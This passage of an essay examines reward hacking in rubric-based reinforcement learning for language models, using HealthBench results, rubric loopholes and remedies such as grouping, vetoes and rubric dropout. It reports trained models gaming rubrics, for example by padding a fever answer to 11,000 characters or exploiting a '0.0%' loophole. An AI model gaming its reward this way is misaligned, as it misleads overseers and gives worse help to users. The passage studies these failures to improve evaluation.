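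The referees were also models, and their instructions were not entirely "rubric-free". They had to rate conciseness and score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. Someone had therefore already decided how to weigh completeness against accuracy. No patients took part in that decision, though most would probably agree with it.

Rule authors can miss such a gap because ordinary answers seldom expose it. A lawyer who has read only half-page answers may not think to write a criterion against ten-page ones, and agreement on half-page answers won't reveal that it's missing. Training produces the ten-page answers, and the lawyer can see at once that the rubric is wrong. Optimisation therefore tests whether a rubric's wording matches what its author meant, but, like the lawyer's own labels, it can't show whether the author is right about tenants.

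### Adding up the criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a direct reply to Mahmoud and colleagues, attributes much of the problem to adding up the criteria. When every criterion earns separate points, a model can miss the one decision that matters and recover the points by meeting easier, less important criteria. The paper tests this with two sets of HealthBench criteria. Coverage is the score on criteria written for individual conversations. Appropriateness is the score on the shared criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training used machine-generated rubrics and neither of these sets.

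| Medical training of a small model, Qwen3-4B | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Criteria added up, with a lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Groups rewritten with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

When asked about a baby with a fever, the model trained on added-up criteria wrote almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion was that the answer should not bury the referral in verbose text.

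In an all-or-nothing group, an answer earns the group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. If the housing rubric grouped the statute (5 points) with the deadline (3), an answer with only the statute would earn nothing from the group. A failure clause also withholds the points if the answer does something the clause names, such as delaying urgent care. Grouping recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness without changing the criteria's wording, while shortening the answers by 42 per cent recovered almost none.

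The result supports the argument about addition, but the best version in the table was still 17 points below the untrained model. Failure clauses also add things to avoid, which is close to the remedy Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation implies. In science, regrouping the same words recovered at most 3.2 points, while regrouping and rewriting the criteria recovered 7.5. For writing tasks, training on added-up criteria improved appropriateness.

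Before training, the researchers had found signs of the problem by editing the untrained model's answers and rescoring them. Naming a relevant medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A harmless paraphrase changed it by about 1 point. A team could run this test on its own rubric in an afternoon.

The comparisons without a rubric also show how much the result depends on the judge. In medicine, two judges from different model families both preferred the untrained model. In science, one preferred it on 1 per cent of pairs and the other on 90 per cent, so using either judge alone would have given a clear-cut result.

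### Negative criteria and changing rubrics

An obvious remedy is to add criteria for what an answer must not do. Deducting points for a violation may be too weak, since a model can earn the points back elsewhere. *V-Rubrics* (2026) instead uses a veto, so an answer with a confirmed violation loses its credit for the other criteria. It is hard to know what to forbid, because a physician can list the facts a good answer needs but not every way an answer could mislead.

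Some teams therefore revise rubrics while the model trains. *CARE* (2026) distinguishes two reasons for doing this: a criterion may contain a loophole, or the rubric may not cover a new kind of bad behaviour. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a system called DR Tulu keeps generating negative rules as it detects new tricks. *AMARIS* (2026) has a language model rewrite the faulty wording and add penalties, which are heavier if the trick has appeared before.

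*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that changing rubrics and negative criteria can reduce reward hacking without solving the problem of detecting it. Both methods depend on detecting the exploit first. If the model used to find exploits misses the same ones as the grader, it may never add a penalty for them.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) remove a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that a trick that satisfies one criterion doesn't always earn a reward. This method doesn't require them to identify the tricks. They tested it on the hardest HealthBench questions, using both the training grader and a stronger judge. Without dropout, the training grader's score climbed to 72 per cent, while the stronger judge's peaked at 31.2 and averaged 28.2 late in training. Dropping about half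 the criteria raised the late average to 30.1. On science questions the improvement was larger, from 50.4 to 57.4, though scores still fell well below their peak of almost 70.

Dropout makes existing criteria harder to exploit, but it can't add missing ones. A stopping signal that Mahmoud and colleagues propose has the same limitation. They measure how closely the model's ordinary answers resemble those it writes with the rubric in front of it. In all four main runs, this measure and the panel's score peaked within 100 steps of each other, and computing the measure doesn't require the panel. It shows when the model has stopped learning to satisfy the rubric, so it is useful only if the rubric is worth satisfying.

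Teams can also test a rubric before training on it by looking for bad answers that score highly, much as ETS asked writing experts to fool e-rater. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave language models questions that the supplied evidence couldn't answer and asked them to write rubrics. Another model then tried to score highly by any means. One question asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents Covid-19, although the evidence contained no prevention trials. The rubric gave full credit for "0.0%", so an answer with that figure scored 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

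Across 150 such questions, between 8 and 26 per cent of rubrics scored an unsupported answer at least as high as the honest one, depending on which model wrote them. On a harder set of 45, rubrics based on the benchmark's own statement of permitted and forbidden claims never failed. But that statement also determined which answers counted as unsupported, so this result is partly circular. Qin and colleagues also found that changing only the model that checked for violations could move one generator's failure rate from 33 to 76 per cent.

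### Who writes the rubric for the test

People can write better criteria than models do on their own. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave LLM judges either rubrics the judges had generated themselves or rubrics written by human annotators. The judges' accuracy in predicting people's preferences was 27 percentage points higher with the human rubrics. The preference labels came from existing collections, so the rubric writers were not simply predicting their own choices. The gap may be smaller on ordinary answers, because the researchers selected difficult pairs, including many where the worse answer was longer or better formatted.

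The annotators wrote their criteria without seeing the answers, to avoid fitting the rubric to them. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) instead has writers of training rubrics read several model answers first, then restate what the user wants and why. Otherwise, a rubric for "improve my Spanish" might reward lists of beginner's vocabulary for someone who already speaks it well. Reading the answers helps rubric writers anticipate failures, but the restatement is still their guess about the user, who could confirm or correct it in a minute.

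A separately written rubric kept out of training gives a fairer test than the training rubric, as the physicians' shared criteria did for the baby with a fever. What the test can reveal depends on who writes the rubric. A second lawyer's rubric might show that the housing chatbot now leaves the deadline until page six. A rubric written by tenants could also measure whether the answer helped them decide by Friday.
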